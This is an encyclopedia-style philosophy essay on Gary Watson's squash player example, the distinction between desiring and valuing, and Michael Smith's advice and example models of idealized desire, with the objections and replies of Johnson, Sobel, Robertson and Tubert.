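# Watson's squash player and the advice model of idealized desire

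## Watson's squash player wants what he does not value

The squash player is a stock example in the philosophy of action. The American philosopher Gary Watson introduced him in *Free Agency* (1975). During a humiliating defeat, the player wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he does not think the blow would be good in any way or that his opponent's pain is worth having. Watson, whose subject was freedom, used the case to distinguish desiring something, which is being moved towards it, from valuing it, which is judging it good or worthwhile. In the 1990s Michael Smith altered the story to argue that what a person has reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of her would want her to do.

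### Acts that are intentional and unfree

On one familiar view, a person is free to the extent that she can do or get what she wants. Watson thought this roughly right, but it implies that every intentional act is free, since anyone who does something intentionally was evidently able to do it. An addict who wants a drug and takes it would therefore be acting freely, yet most people would hesitate to call him a free agent in the matter. Isaiah Berlin had raised a related difficulty for philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events causally necessitate everything that happens. If determinism is true, Berlin asked, what reason is there to hold ordinary people responsible that would not apply equally to kleptomaniacs?

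Watson replied that the difference between free and unfree acts, as people normally draw it, has nothing to do with determinism. He traced it to an ambiguity in the phrase "what a person most wants", which can mean either the object of her strongest desire, with strength measured by what she ends up doing, or the thing she ranks highest. An addict may satisfy his strongest desire and so miss what he ranks highest, in which case his own will is the obstacle.

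### An urge with no entry on the matrix

A person can want what he does not value only if valuing a thing and being moved to get it can have different sources. Watson explained this by contrasting David Hume's view of reason with Plato's. For Hume, people use reason to find out what is true and false, including how to get what they want, but the wanting has to come from somewhere else. For Plato, judging a thing good already draws a person to it, and appetite is a separate source of motivation.

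He restated the contrast in the terms of decision theory. An agent assigns each possible outcome *s* an initial value V(*s*), and estimates the probability P(*s*|*a*) that the outcome will follow if she performs action *a*. The expected desirability of the action is then

D(*a*) = Σ P(*s*|*a*) × V(*s*),

the sum running over all the outcomes, and a rational agent performs the action for which D is highest. A Humean thinks reasoning consists in estimating the probabilities and doing the sum, whatever initial values the agent happens to start with. A Platonist thinks the initial values are themselves a matter for reasoning.

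In Watson's example, the blow has no positive entry at all on the squash player's "desirability matrix", so the thought of injury and disgrace does not outweigh any value he places on it. Suppose another player assigns +2 to landing the blow and −100 to its consequences. If he were guaranteed that there would be no consequences, the +2 would remain, and by his own valuation he would have something to gain by hitting. Under the same guarantee, Watson's player would still have the urge to hit but nothing to gain by it, because the strength of his urge is not part of V.

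In the same sentence, Watson also described a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She and the player desire these things "in spite of themselves", and neither values what they desire at all. Watson distinguished this from a milder and surely more common mismatch, in which a person sees some good in what she desires but desires it out of proportion to that good. Someone at a party may think that another glass of wine would be pleasant but that driving home sober is much more important, and still want the wine more.

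To show that the complete split could last, and not only occur in passing fits like those of the mother and the player, Watson described a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He compared this man with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will make for the most fulfilling life. The celibate counted sex as a good but found more to say for celibacy, so he has given something up, however small. The man who blames the devil never counted his inclinations in favour of anything, so he thinks he loses nothing by abstaining.

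Watson raised the objection that giving in would at least be pleasurable, and that pleasure is worth something. He then partly withdrew it, because an anxious man may get no pleasure from indulgence, and it is not obvious that pleasure is good regardless of what one takes pleasure in. He left the question open, and allowed that, apart from transitory impulses, desires with nothing to be said for them may be rare. This concession does little damage to his theory of freedom, because a desire out of proportion to its value is enough to move a person against what she values most. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the squash player as a clear example of wanting something one does not value at all. A player who expected to enjoy the blow, and who thought enjoyment good whatever its object, would give it a small positive value in his matrix.

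### A reason to be rid of the desire

Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of an action a normative reason for it, whether or not it moves anyone. Watson did not use the term in 1975, but he argued in a footnote that a person's desire to do something does not imply that he has a reason to do it, or even that he thinks he has one. The squash player's urge to hit his opponent explains why his grip tightens on the racquet, but it does not count in favour of hitting him.

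Watson allowed that any desire can provide a reason of a sort. An unsatisfied desire may hurt or get in the way of other things, which is a reason to get rid of it. Satisfying the desire is one way to do that, and tranquillizers and cold showers are others. For the squash player, then, breaking his opponent's nose and taking a cold shower are both ways of calming down. When a person values something, however, they have a reason to get the thing itself, and a pill that removed the desire for it would be no substitute.

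Killmister reports in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, later drew a similar distinction. In Bratman's view, a desire that moves someone only because she aims to get rid of it does not supply a "justifying end". Killmister's examples complicate this. Her character Sally thinks her fear of flying is irrational, yet in one version of the story she treats it as a good reason to drive, because she sees the fear as part of who she is. Someone can therefore find a motive unreasonable and still count it as a reason, though Watson's player does not count his.

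### The source of a want and its content

The squash player's desire is violent, but Watson denied that the content of a desire determines whether the person values what he wants. A man who wants to eat may be hungry, want nourishment, enjoy eating, or all three, and we cannot tell which from the words "he wants to eat". The same goes for wanting to strike someone. A duellist who, on calm reflection, thinks honour requires him to strike a man who insulted him may want exactly what the squash player wants, and he values it. The player's urge presumably comes from anger, which, on Watson's view, partly consists in a spontaneous inclination to attack that arises and persists whatever the angry person judges to be good.

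Upbringing, like appetite and passion, can make people want what they do not value. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may recoil from it long after she has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. She thinks of her aversion in moral terms and feels guilt, but if it comes only from her upbringing, she does not, in Watson's sense, value staying married. Watson thought appetite and value were compatible. People value dining and sex largely because they have appetites for them, and would think it a loss to be fed tasteless capsules and never feel hungry. But having an appetite for something is not enough to make it something a person values.

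A harder complication is that a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts. At match point the player may mutter that his opponent deserves it. Watson thought such a person would probably regret the lapse once calm, and he admitted that these cases make it hard to say what someone's values are. By his definition, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He conceded that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with a worked-out conception of such a life.

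The definition also does not guarantee that a person has a normative reason to do what he values. A cruel man might calmly and sincerely include his rivals' suffering among his ends. He would then value the blow, but Watson's distinction does not establish whether anything really counted in favour of it.

### Two systems, and the quarrel with Frankfurt

Watson built his account of unfree action from these materials. An agent's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, yields her judgment about what to do in her situation, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, since never feeling any inclination to act on a supposed value would be evidence that she did not hold it. But unfree action is possible because they need not coincide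 completely. A free agent can translate her values into action. The kleptomaniac steals from desires that operate independently of his values, which is why people tend to call his thefts unfree. The thefts would be no freer if those desires were undetermined and arose at random.

If the squash player did swing, he would act intentionally and against his own valuational system, but that alone would not make him a victim of compulsion. Watson said that it would take further argument to show that such agents are unable to get what they value, and that the distinction between desiring and valuing cannot by itself separate compulsion from ordinary weakness of will. He returned to the question in his 1977 paper "Skepticism about Weakness of Will". Smith, in *Gary Watson*, reads that paper as a challenge to the everyday idea that the weak-willed person could have controlled himself but failed to.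 Every explanation Watson could find turned the failure into a change of mind or an incapacity, so he proposed to ask instead whether the person has normal powers of self-control. Smith thinks it unreasonable to demand a further explanation, and he defends the everyday idea on the grounds that the weak person, unlike the compulsive one, would have held back had things gone only slightly differently.

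Watson's main rival was Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 had explained freedom of the will using second-order volitions, which are desires about which desires to act on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. Watson objected that second-order volitions are only more desires. Adding them to a conflict doesn't show why any of the competing desires is more the person's own, and she might be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one desire. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, rather than the order of a desire, makes it the person's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt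 later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance towards them.

Watson also thought Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. People deciding what to do mostly ask which action is worth pursuing, and seldom begin by examining their desires. The squash player may well want his urge not to move him to act, but if so, that is because he sees no value in hitting his opponent.

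### Watson's later doubts

In *Free Will*, Watson (1982) next objected to Frankfurt that the rulers in *Brave New World* might have given their citizens second-order volitions that work perfectly well. He granted in a footnote that the objection applies equally to his own "Free Agency" (1975). Conditioning could produce a person whose values and motives agree completely, and the 1975 account offers no ground for calling her unfree.

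In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), Watson found his own account too rationalistic because it conflated valuing something with judging it good. A person can judge something good without caring about it, or pursue something wholeheartedly for the thrill of it, without misgivings, while thinking another course better. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, develops the first point using Samuel Scheffler's analysis, on which to value a thing is to judge it valuable, to be emotionally attuned to it, to see oneself as having reason for that emotion, and to have certain motivations. Mitchell-Yellin judges a life of meditation on a mountaintop worthwhile but has no wish to lead it. He thinks the judgement still moves him, since he would mind if someone outlawed the ascetic life. This saves a weaker form of Watson's claim that to think a thing good is already to want it.

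The squash player example survives these revisions better than the theory it was meant to support. The player is motivated to strike the blow, but he neither judges it good nor cares about it in Scheffler's fuller sense. The thrill-seeker from Watson's 1987 paper is harder to distinguish from him, since both want something they do not think best. But the thrill-seeker is wholeheartedly behind what he does, while the player wants the blow in spite of himself.

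Watson's 1975 example is also much less detailed than the version in later arguments about reasons. Watson compared the player's desire with the player's own values, as he would state them when calm and honest, rather than with the desires of an idealized self. That standard requires far less than full information and perfect rationality. Smith added the handshake at the end of the match. Watson did not say what the player should do next or whether he swings.

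## Michael Smith's argument for advice over example

In the 1990s, Smith used the squash player example to ask what someone in that state has reason to do once the match is over. He drew on Bernard Williams, who had argued that a person's reasons depend on the conclusions she could reach by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. He also drew on Peter Railton, who had explained what is good for a person in terms of what a fully informed version of that person would want him to want.

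### Gin, petrol and a glass of milk

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1981) distinguished two readings of the sentence "A has a reason to φ", where φ stands for any action. On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if φ-ing would serve some motive of A's. On the external reading, it can be true whatever A's motives are. Williams thought it very plausible that all external statements are false. Views of this kind are called internalism about reasons. They hold that a person has a reason to act only if the act is suitably connected to what she is, or could rationally become, motivated to do.

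Williams gives a counterexample to the crudest form of internalism, on which any desire gives a person a reason to do what would satisfy it. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He wants to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, and if he does so, his desire and his false belief explain why. He thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he has none.

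Deliberation can also do more than correct mistakes. A person may work out how to fit two aims into one day, or imagine an outcome vividly enough to stop wanting it. But Williams held that deliberation has to start from something already in the person. In Henry James's story, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation would motivate him to join, then on Williams's view the family are wrong. Part of Williams's argument was that people must be able to act for their reasons, so that a reason can help to explain what somebody does. Robert Johnson later used this requirement to argue against Smith.

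In "Moral Realism" (1986), Railton was concerned with what is good for a person. He imagined turning an actual person, A, into A+ by giving him complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination and faultless reasoning about means. Railton asked what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's condition and circumstances. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

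In a footnote, Railton explained why he did not ask what A+ wants for himself. A+ presumably does not want more information, because he already has all of it, while A may badly need some. Railton also admitted that A+ might be unable to set his own present desires aside when he considers A's position.

### Who is supposed to act?

Smith extended this way of thinking from a person's good to her reasons. On the view in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which Smith later summarized in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), a person's normative reasons depend on the desires she would have if her beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Her beliefs about means would contain no ignorance or error, and her desires would be suitably general and form a coherent, unified set. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's next statement of the view, quotes him on how far this might go. Someone with many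 specific desires may find that a more general desire would justify them, and may then think the enlarged set more rational. Repeating this could bring "wholesale shifts" in what she wants. Smith's idealization therefore changes people much more than telling the gin drinker about the petrol would.

Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995, reprinted 2004) opens with the claim that there is an "analytic connection", one that holds because of the concepts involved, between a person's reasons in a given situation and what she would desire to do in it if she were fully rational. This wording is ambiguous. The fully rational self might desire to do something herself, or she might desire that the actual person do it.

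To separate these readings, Smith asked his readers to picture two worlds, as García Duque (2019), in *The concept of 'rationality' in the practical sphere*, explains. A+ lives in the evaluating world and looks across at A in the evaluated world. Writing ⇔ for "if and only if", the two models are:

Example model: A has a reason to φ ⇔ A+ wants A+ to φ in the evaluating world.

Advice model: A has a reason to φ ⇔ A+ wants A to φ in the evaluated world.

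In *Ethics and the A Priori* (2004), Smith colloquially describes the difference as one between following the example of our idealized selves and following their advice. "Advice" is figurative, because the idealized self (A+) does not have to tell the actual self (A) anything. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, calls the relevant attitude an "advising desire", a desire about what the less rational self should do.

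### The handshake and the exit

Smith told the altered squash story in the first person, in a passage that García Duque quotes in full. His urge to hit his opponent comes entirely from anger and frustration, so it vanishes when we imagine him cool, calm and fully rational. In that state he would be moved to show good sportsmanship by walking straight over and shaking his opponent's hand. Smith thought it does not follow that he has reason to do this while he is still furious, because he might act on the urge if he went near his opponent. Instead, he has reason to "smile politely and leave the scene as soon as possible". Philip Pettit and Smith retold the story in 2006 with a woman as the player. In their version, which Tubert quotes, she should leave the court without a word and calm down.

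Let A be this woman and A+ her fully rational self. On the example model, A+ would walk over and shake hands, so A has a reason to do the same. On the advice model, A+ takes into account that A would probably hit her opponent if she came within reach, and so wants A to leave.

Some invented numbers make the comparison exact. Let a handshake be worth 5, let a blow cost 100, and let leaving the court be worth 0. If whoever walks over has a chance *p* of striking the opponent, and otherwise shakes hands, then the expected desirability of walking over, D, is the sum of the two values, each weighted by its probability:

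D(walk over) = (1 − *p*) × 5 + *p* × (−100) = 5 − 105*p*.

For A+, *p* is 0, so walking over is worth 5 and is better than leaving. If *p* is 90% for A, walking over is worth −89.5, and leaving is much better. The two options are equally good when 5 − 105*p* equals 0, which is when *p* is about 4.8%. With these stakes, A+ would want A to leave the court even if A had only a one in twenty chance of lashing out.

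A+ values sportsmanship as much when she considers A as when she considers herself. Only the person who walks across the court differs, and she thinks A's attempt at a handshake is much less likely than her own to end in one. This answers García Duque's charge that A+ has to settle for less than the best advice.

Overton explains the advice model by saying that A should ask what her better self, A+, would do if she were A, but this isn't quite right. If A+ became just like A, temper included, she would do whatever A does, and A would learn nothing from her. If A+ stayed calm, she would shake hands, which is the answer the example model already gives. Tubert makes a related point in explaining why internalists need an adviser. When A's condition prevents her from deliberating soundly, it makes no sense to ask what a sound deliberator would do when not deliberating soundly. Smith avoided the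 difficulty by treating A+ and A as two people, so that A+ has the desire about what A should do and A acts.

### What A+ has to take as given

A+ has to treat A's temper as part of A's circumstances. She cannot treat everything in A's mind this way, or the gin drinker's better self would have to go along with his desire for the contents of the bottle. In a passage Tubert quotes, Smith gives an example of a preference that does belong to the circumstances. Two people are choosing where to drink after work, and one prefers wine while the other prefers beer. The good wine at the local wine bar is a reason for the wine drinker to go there, but the beer drinker can rightly reply that it is no reason for him. Tubert complains that Smith never said how to tell such preferences from the desires that A+ may disregard.

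Tubert proposes that A+ should hold A's unmotivated desires and abilities fixed and correct the reasoning that connects them with action. A motivated desire depends rationally on other desires, such as wanting to catch the number 5 bus because one wants to go to the beach and believes the bus goes there. Someone who simply wakes up wanting a day at the beach has an unmotivated desire. Tubert's rule gives the right answer about the petrol. The man still wants a gin and tonic, but he no longer wants what is in this particular bottle, because that desire depended on a mistake.

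Tubert's rule is less helpful with the squash player. Her urge comes from anger and does not depend rationally on any other desire, so it appears to be unmotivated, and A+ must take it into account, which is what Smith needs. But Tubert also says that a strong craving for pickles may give a woman called Irina a reason to eat some. The craving and the urge are both unmotivated, and Tubert's rule does not explain why A+ would treat the craving as something to satisfy and the urge as a danger to avoid. Tubert could reply that the player's other desires outweigh her urge, but the urge would then still give her a small reason to hit her opponent, which Watson had denied. Watson's distinction between desiring and valuing would explain the difference if Irina thinks the pickles are worth having and the player sees no value in hitting her opponent. A+ would then have to consult A's value judgements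 as well as her desires.

### Would all fully rational people want the same things?

Smith also held, contrary to Williams, that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, whatever desires they began with. Otherwise, Smith argued, the objects of idealized desires would be too arbitrary to justify anything. He accepted that, on his account, there are no normative reasons at all if rational people would not converge. The claim leaves room for differences of taste, because the ideal counterparts of the wine drinker and the beer drinker could agree that each should go where he will enjoy the drink.

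Critics doubted that convergence would happen. Overton saw no obvious reason why the search for coherence must change all of a person's arbitrary desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), Richard Joyce accepted much of Smith's theory but thought the desires a person ends up with depend on the ones she starts with.

In 2024, Smith conceded that his argument for convergence had failed. He imagined two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each weigh the other's premises as carefully as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Smith could say which of them had reasoned from bad premises only if he already knew what is desirable. But he had hoped to show that there are facts about what is desirable by showing that ideal reasoners converge. In *The Moral Problem* he had blamed such disagreements on group-think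 or intellectual arrogance, but he now admitted that he had not shown how to identify either without assuming what is desirable. He still thinks that all reflective agents have the same basic moral obligations, but he now argues for this from what it takes to be a good specimen of an agent.

The advice model does not require rational people's desires to converge. Smith's squash argument compares one person with her own ideal counterpart, so what anyone else's counterpart wants does not matter. Suppose another loser's ideal self cared nothing for sportsmanship and wanted to stay and study the winner's serve. That loser might also be too angry to stay safely, so following her ideal self's example would again conflict with following its advice. Tubert, who agrees with Williams that reasons depend on each person's existing motives, adopts the advice model without claiming that rational people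 would agree.

### Does her temper let her off?

A natural objection is that the player still has a reason to shake hands, and that Smith excuses her because of her own bad temper. García Duque argues along these lines. He says we teach people sportsmanship and self-control and expect them to show both in defeat. If the player can deliberate at all, she can shake hands, and nothing prevents A+ from advising her to. García Duque concludes that the distinction between the two models is artificial.

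This conclusion doesn't follow. If a player has enough self-control that her chance of striking is below 4.8%, on the invented numbers, A+ also wants her to walk over. The models then imply the same thing for her but different things for a player who lacks that control, and Smith needs only one such player to show that the models differ.

García Duque's claim is more plausible if he means that sportsmanship still gives A some reason to shake hands. Williams pointed out that a person can have a reason to do one thing and stronger reasons to do another. In the calculation for A, the 10% chance of a handshake contributes +0.5 to the value of walking over, and the 90% chance of a blow contributes −90. A therefore seems to have a very weak reason to walk over and a very strong reason to stay away. Pettit and Smith wrote that she has "no reason at all" to walk over and shake hands, which looks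 too strong unless a blow is certain.

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about Professor Procrastinate, a reviewer whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986. An editor invites him to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, whereas if he declines, the editor will find somebody else. Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because he can accept and then write the review. Actualists say that he ought to decline, because of what he would actually do after accepting. A+ reasons like an actualist when she wants A off the court. Possibilists make the same complaint against actualists, that people should not escape a duty by pointing to their own vices.

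The two cases may differ, however, in what the person can do. The professor can write the review. Tubert describes the squash player as unable to resist hitting her opponent if she goes near her. If that is so, she cannot choose to shake hands, and a possibilist would also advise her to leave the court. One may wish that a friend could do something impossible, but one would not advise her to do it. Tubert quotes a later remark of Williams's that "I cannot" acts as a stopper to advice, because an adviser offers the person something to decide to do.

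If A cannot control herself, there is no point in advising her to, but that doesn't follow if she only probably won't. The 90% chance that she hits her opponent could reflect either. Her control may be likely to give way however hard she tries, or she may be likely to choose to hit when she could have held back. In the second case, a possibilist will say that she ought to walk over and behave herself, and Smith has to side with the actualist to resist this. Even then, A+ can want A to leave without approving of her, and might also want her to learn to control her temper before the next match.

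### The cost of self-control

Smith defended the advice model again in 2024, with a case in which the person can do what his ideal self would do. A man wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. He can eat a chocolate now or an apple, and the apple would bring him more pleasure in the long run. His ideal counterpart eats the apple, but the man himself has the chocolate in front of him and wants it more. He can still make himself choose the apple, but only through a painful exercise of self-control, such as pinching himself until the desire shifts.

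On the example model, the man has most reason to eat the apple, because that is what his counterpart does. Smith thinks the right answer depends on how painful self-control would be for the man. The counterpart wants the man to have the best balance of pleasure over pain. If the pain of self-control outweighs the apple's advantage, the counterpart will not want the man to eat it, so the man does not have most reason to eat it.

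A possibilist can accept this verdict more easily than the one about the squash court, since it does not depend on predicting that the man will misbehave. He could eat the apple, but the pain involved counts against eating it. The same reasoning applies to a squash player who can certainly hold her temper, but only with an effort. If the effort counts for 8 against shaking hands on the invented scale, walking over to do so is worth 5 − 8 = −3, and A+ still wants her to leave. If it counts for only 2 against, she has most reason to stay and shake hands, however much she would rather go.

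## Robert Johnson's objection and the replies to it

Railton and Smith asked what A+ would want for A, rather than what A+ would do, partly to avoid a mistake that Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy in 1978. Robert Johnson agreed that it is a mistake, but in papers from 1997 and 1999 he objected that the advice model avoids it only by cutting the connection between a person's reasons and anything that could motivate her. Without that connection, Johnson thought, the model is no longer a form of internalism.

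### How the anger drops out

The fallacy can arise whenever someone analyses a claim by asking what would be true under some other condition. The mistake is to overlook that this condition would also affect whether the claim is true. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes Johnson's 1999 definition, on which the fallacy is to overlook dependencies between a claim and either half of the "if … then" statement meant to analyse it.

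On the example model, the furious squash player, A, has a reason to leave the court if and only if she would be motivated to leave if she were fully rational. The model goes wrong in four steps:

1. A is furious and will probably hit her opponent if she stays, so she has a reason to leave.
2. If A were fully rational, she would not be furious.
3. If she were not furious, she would be no danger to anyone and would have no motive to leave.
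4. The example model therefore implies, wrongly, that A has no reason to leave.

The same thing happens with reasons to find something out. A person who doesn't know which of two medicines is safe has a reason to look it up, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to. Similarly, many people have good reason to become more rational, but a fully rational person would not want to become more rational.

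The example model can also wrongly imply that a person has a reason, as it did with the handshake. *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (Sobel 2001) borrows a case about well-being from James Griffin. A+ has a trained palate and prizes an expensive wine that tastes to A just like the cheap one. It is hard to believe that A would be much better off with the expensive bottle.

The advice model handles all of these cases, because A+ can want A to leave the court, look up the medicine and buy the cheap wine without wanting to do any of these things herself.

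### Nobody wants to leave the court

Johnson's 1997 paper, "Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational", replied to Smith. In a passage that Tubert quotes, Johnson observed that A+'s desire about what A should do is not a motivation to do anything. It does not follow from A+'s wanting A to act in a certain way "that anyone at all desires to do those things".

On the squash court, A+ does not want to leave, because she is calm and would rather shake hands. A wants to hit her opponent, and the advice model, as Smith stated it, does not require any other desire she may have to favour leaving. A could therefore have a reason to leave even though neither she nor her ideal self had any motive to do so.

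The objection matters beyond whether Smith may call himself an internalist. Williams thought that a reason must be something the person could act on, and Lord and Plunkett (2017) set out several arguments for this view in *Reasons internalism*. One is that we tell people about their reasons to point out what they would be wrong, by their own standards, to ignore, which seems to require some link between reasons and what could motivate them. Another is that people ought to be motivated by their reasons, and "ought" implies "can". If the danger A poses could never motivate her to leave, it is unclear in what sense it is a reason for her.

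Smith could restore the link by adding that A would be motivated to take the advice if she were rational. But A's reasons would then depend on what a rational A would be motivated to do, as they do in the example model. This brings back the original problem, because a rational A would have calmed down and would no longer need to leave. Johnson concluded that the advice model either is not a form of internalism or collapses into the example model.

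Johnson preferred the example model and thought it could easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. In his view, Smith had proposed a less ambitious conception of practical rationality, not a different kind of internalism. The example model might answer Smith by letting A+ keep her temper and manage it well. She would feel the urge to hit her opponent, see where it was leading and walk off the court, and A would have reason to follow her example.

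Johnson's proposal works only if someone can be rational while in a rage, and Smith's A+ had no rage. Williams had noticed this difficulty in a reply to John McDowell, which Tubert quotes. Aristotle's *phronimos*, the person of practical wisdom, has such moderate passions that he does not need self-control, so he could never be in the position of someone who must guard against her temper. The proposal therefore gives the right answer about the squash player, but only by making A+ much less than ideal.

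### Sobel lets the link go

Sobel independently came to a similar view of the advice model, but he thought we should reject internalism. He argued first that Williams's requirement that reasons be able to explain actions could not support internalism. Suppose the requirement means only that a consideration can be a reason for someone if, in some possible situation, it would motivate her to act. Then almost any consideration qualifies. A woman with no interest in counting blades of grass might acquire one through radical brain surgery, but that possibility does not give her a reason to count them now. To exclude such cases, Williams has to add that she must be deliberating soundly from her actual motives. But this addition makes the requirement the same as internalism, so it cannot be an argument for internalism.

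Sobel then argued that internalism is false because some reasons are fragile. A's reason to do something is fragile if A has it and A+ lacks it, because idealizing A destroys whatever gave rise to it. He expected fragile reasons to be common, since turning anyone into an ideal adviser takes extreme changes. Sobel did not discuss the squash player, but Tubert points out that the player's reason to leave is fragile.

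Sobel gave up internalism but remained a subjectivist, someone who holds that a person has the reasons she has because of her own motives. A's reason to leave, for instance, might depend on her not wanting to injure people. Sobel denied only that the reason must also be able to motivate her to leave. He pointed out that people often say they had a reason all along but had no way of knowing it. Ignoring such a reason does not make someone irrational, but Sobel thought it was still a reason.

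Sobel's reply gives the right verdict on the squash player however angry she is. She has a reason to leave the court even if she can notice nothing but her opponent's face. But Sobel concedes Johnson's main point, and anyone who adopted the advice model to defend Williams will find that too large a concession.

### Leaving while still furious

Teresa Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, thought Sobel had conceded too much. She took Williams to mean that if a consideration gives A a reason to act, then in some possible situation A deliberates soundly and acts because of that consideration. In that situation A needs to be informed and rational about the matter at hand, but not about everything. Someone whose ignorance gives him a reason to go to the library can realize that he is ignorant and go for that reason. It doesn't matter that his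 fully informed counterpart has no reason to go.

The squash player can do something similar. While still furious, she might notice her hand tightening on the racquet, realize what she is about to do, and leave for that reason. Her reason to leave can therefore motivate her even though it is fragile in Sobel's sense. Robertson's reply succeeds for players capable of this much self-awareness, which probably includes most angry people, and Sobel's argument does not undermine internalism about their reasons.

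Mark van Roojen had already argued in 2000 for a less idealized form of internalism. According to Tubert, he used a less-than-ideal adviser to answer the conditional fallacy. Robertson reports that his examples count against requiring full information and full rationality, but not against a more modest requirement. A modestly improved version of the squash player would know how angry she was and what would happen if she stayed.

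It is hard to decide how much to improve the player's imagined self. At match point Watson's player may mutter that his opponent deserves it, and an improved self who was still in a rage might agree. The improved self has to be free of that thought but still angry enough to need to leave. People can be angry in this clear-headed way, as when someone says that he is too angry to discuss something now. But van Roojen and Robertson can no longer say, as Smith did, that a person's reasons depend on desires that are immune to all reasoned criticism, so they need some other way of deciding which mistakes to correct.

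### Reasons that vanish when noticed

Sobel also described what he called superfragile reasons, which a person cannot have and be motivated by at the same time. He imagined a food with a singular taste that people are glad to have tried but never want to taste again. They would recommend it to people who haven't tried it. Yet the taste could never motivate anyone to try the food, since only people who have tried it know the taste, and they no longer want it. Sobel said only that this "might be" a superfragile reason.

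Robertson doubted that it was. She argued that someone has a reason to try the food because it has a singular taste he has never experienced, and that he can learn this and act on it before tasting it. She found another example more tempting, which she remembered Harry Frankfurt suggesting to her. Perhaps only people who have raised a child can see the value of doing so. She was sympathetic to this idea but thought that, strictly speaking, it was untrue. Tubert agrees with her about such cases, because a person could come to believe that an experience was worthwhile on the word of someone she trusted.

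Robertson also had a logical reply. Let P stand for "this consideration gives A a reason to act" and Q for "A acts because this consideration motivates her", and write ◇ for "it is possible that". Then:

Superfragile reasons: not ◇(P and Q).

Internalism: if P, then ◇Q.

Both can be true, just as a carpenter who used one nail in a table could have used another in the same place, though not both at once. Robertson's logic is sound, but it supports a rather thin form of internalism, in which A's reason counts as able to motivate her even if it could do so only in situations where it was no longer a reason for her. Williams wanted people to be able to act for the reasons they have, which seems to require more.

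In *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, Simon Robertson (2019) discusses two cases from other writers that are harder to dismiss than the food case. Elijah Millgram's Archie is so insensitive that he upsets the bereaved, which is a reason for him to stay away from a funeral. If he were able to appreciate this reason, he would be sensitive enough to go. Mark Schroeder's Nate loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. There is a surprise party for him in the living room, so he has a reason to go in, but if anyone tells him about it, the reason disappears. Robertson still defends the thesis that people can act for any reason they have, and argues that the cases depend on how we tell one reason from another.

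The squash player differs from both men because she can notice her anger and remain angry. But an example that Teresa Robertson herself described can be adapted to raise a problem for the squash player's case. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma seems to have an excellent reason to take the pill, yet no version of her who deliberated soundly would want to take it. Robertson called this an apparent counterexample to Williams and could not settle whether it was a real one. A squash player would be in a similar position if her rage prevented all clear thought and a single clear thought would dispel it. She would have a reason to leave, but any version of her who thought soundly would want to stay and shake hands.

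### Tubert's adviser and the player past listening

Tubert defends internalism and the advice model together. On her account, A+ must take account of A's capacities and basic desires, meaning those that do not depend on other desires. She replies to Johnson that A's motivation has a place in the model because the advice starts from desires A already has. She also tightens the requirement that reasons be able to explain actions. A consideration gives A a reason to act only if, in some possible situation, it motivates her to act without any change in her basic desires and capacities. This excludes the brain surgery that worried Sobel.

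This answers Johnson's objection in the case of an ordinary angry player. If she doesn't want to injure anyone and can recognize that she might, there is a possible situation in which she leaves for that reason. The person who leaves is A in her actual state, so the advice model remains distinct from the example model. Johnson was still right that advice alone does not provide the link with motivation, which Tubert provides by restricting what A+ may advise.

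The restriction has an awkward consequence. Tubert accepts that a consideration is not a reason for a person if she cannot recognize and respond to it in her actual circumstances. The danger would then give a player too enraged to take it in no reason to leave the court, while giving a slightly calmer player a strong one. Most people would say that the angrier player had at least as much reason to leave.

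Philip Pettit and Smith could avoid this result. In "External Reasons" (2006), they proposed that A has a reason to do something only if A+ wants A to do it. The reason is internal if A also has the capacity to recognize and respond to the fact that A+ wants this, and external if A lacks that capacity. The danger could then be an external reason for the enraged player to leave. Tubert replies that Pettit and Smith cannot accept external reasons of this sort. They hold that A+ wants A to stay away from her opponent because A could not control herself, so A+ is taking A's incapacities into account. If A+ does so consistently, Tubert argues, she will not advise A to act on considerations to which A cannot respond, any more than one would advise a friend to flap her wings and fly to work.

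This argument confuses being unable to do what the advice recommends with being unable to grasp why one should do it. A person who cannot fly to work is unable to follow the advice. The enraged player can leave the court even if she doesn't grasp why she should, since she might storm off in disgust or let her partner lead her away. A+ would be glad of either, and Smith's formula requires only that A+ want A to leave.

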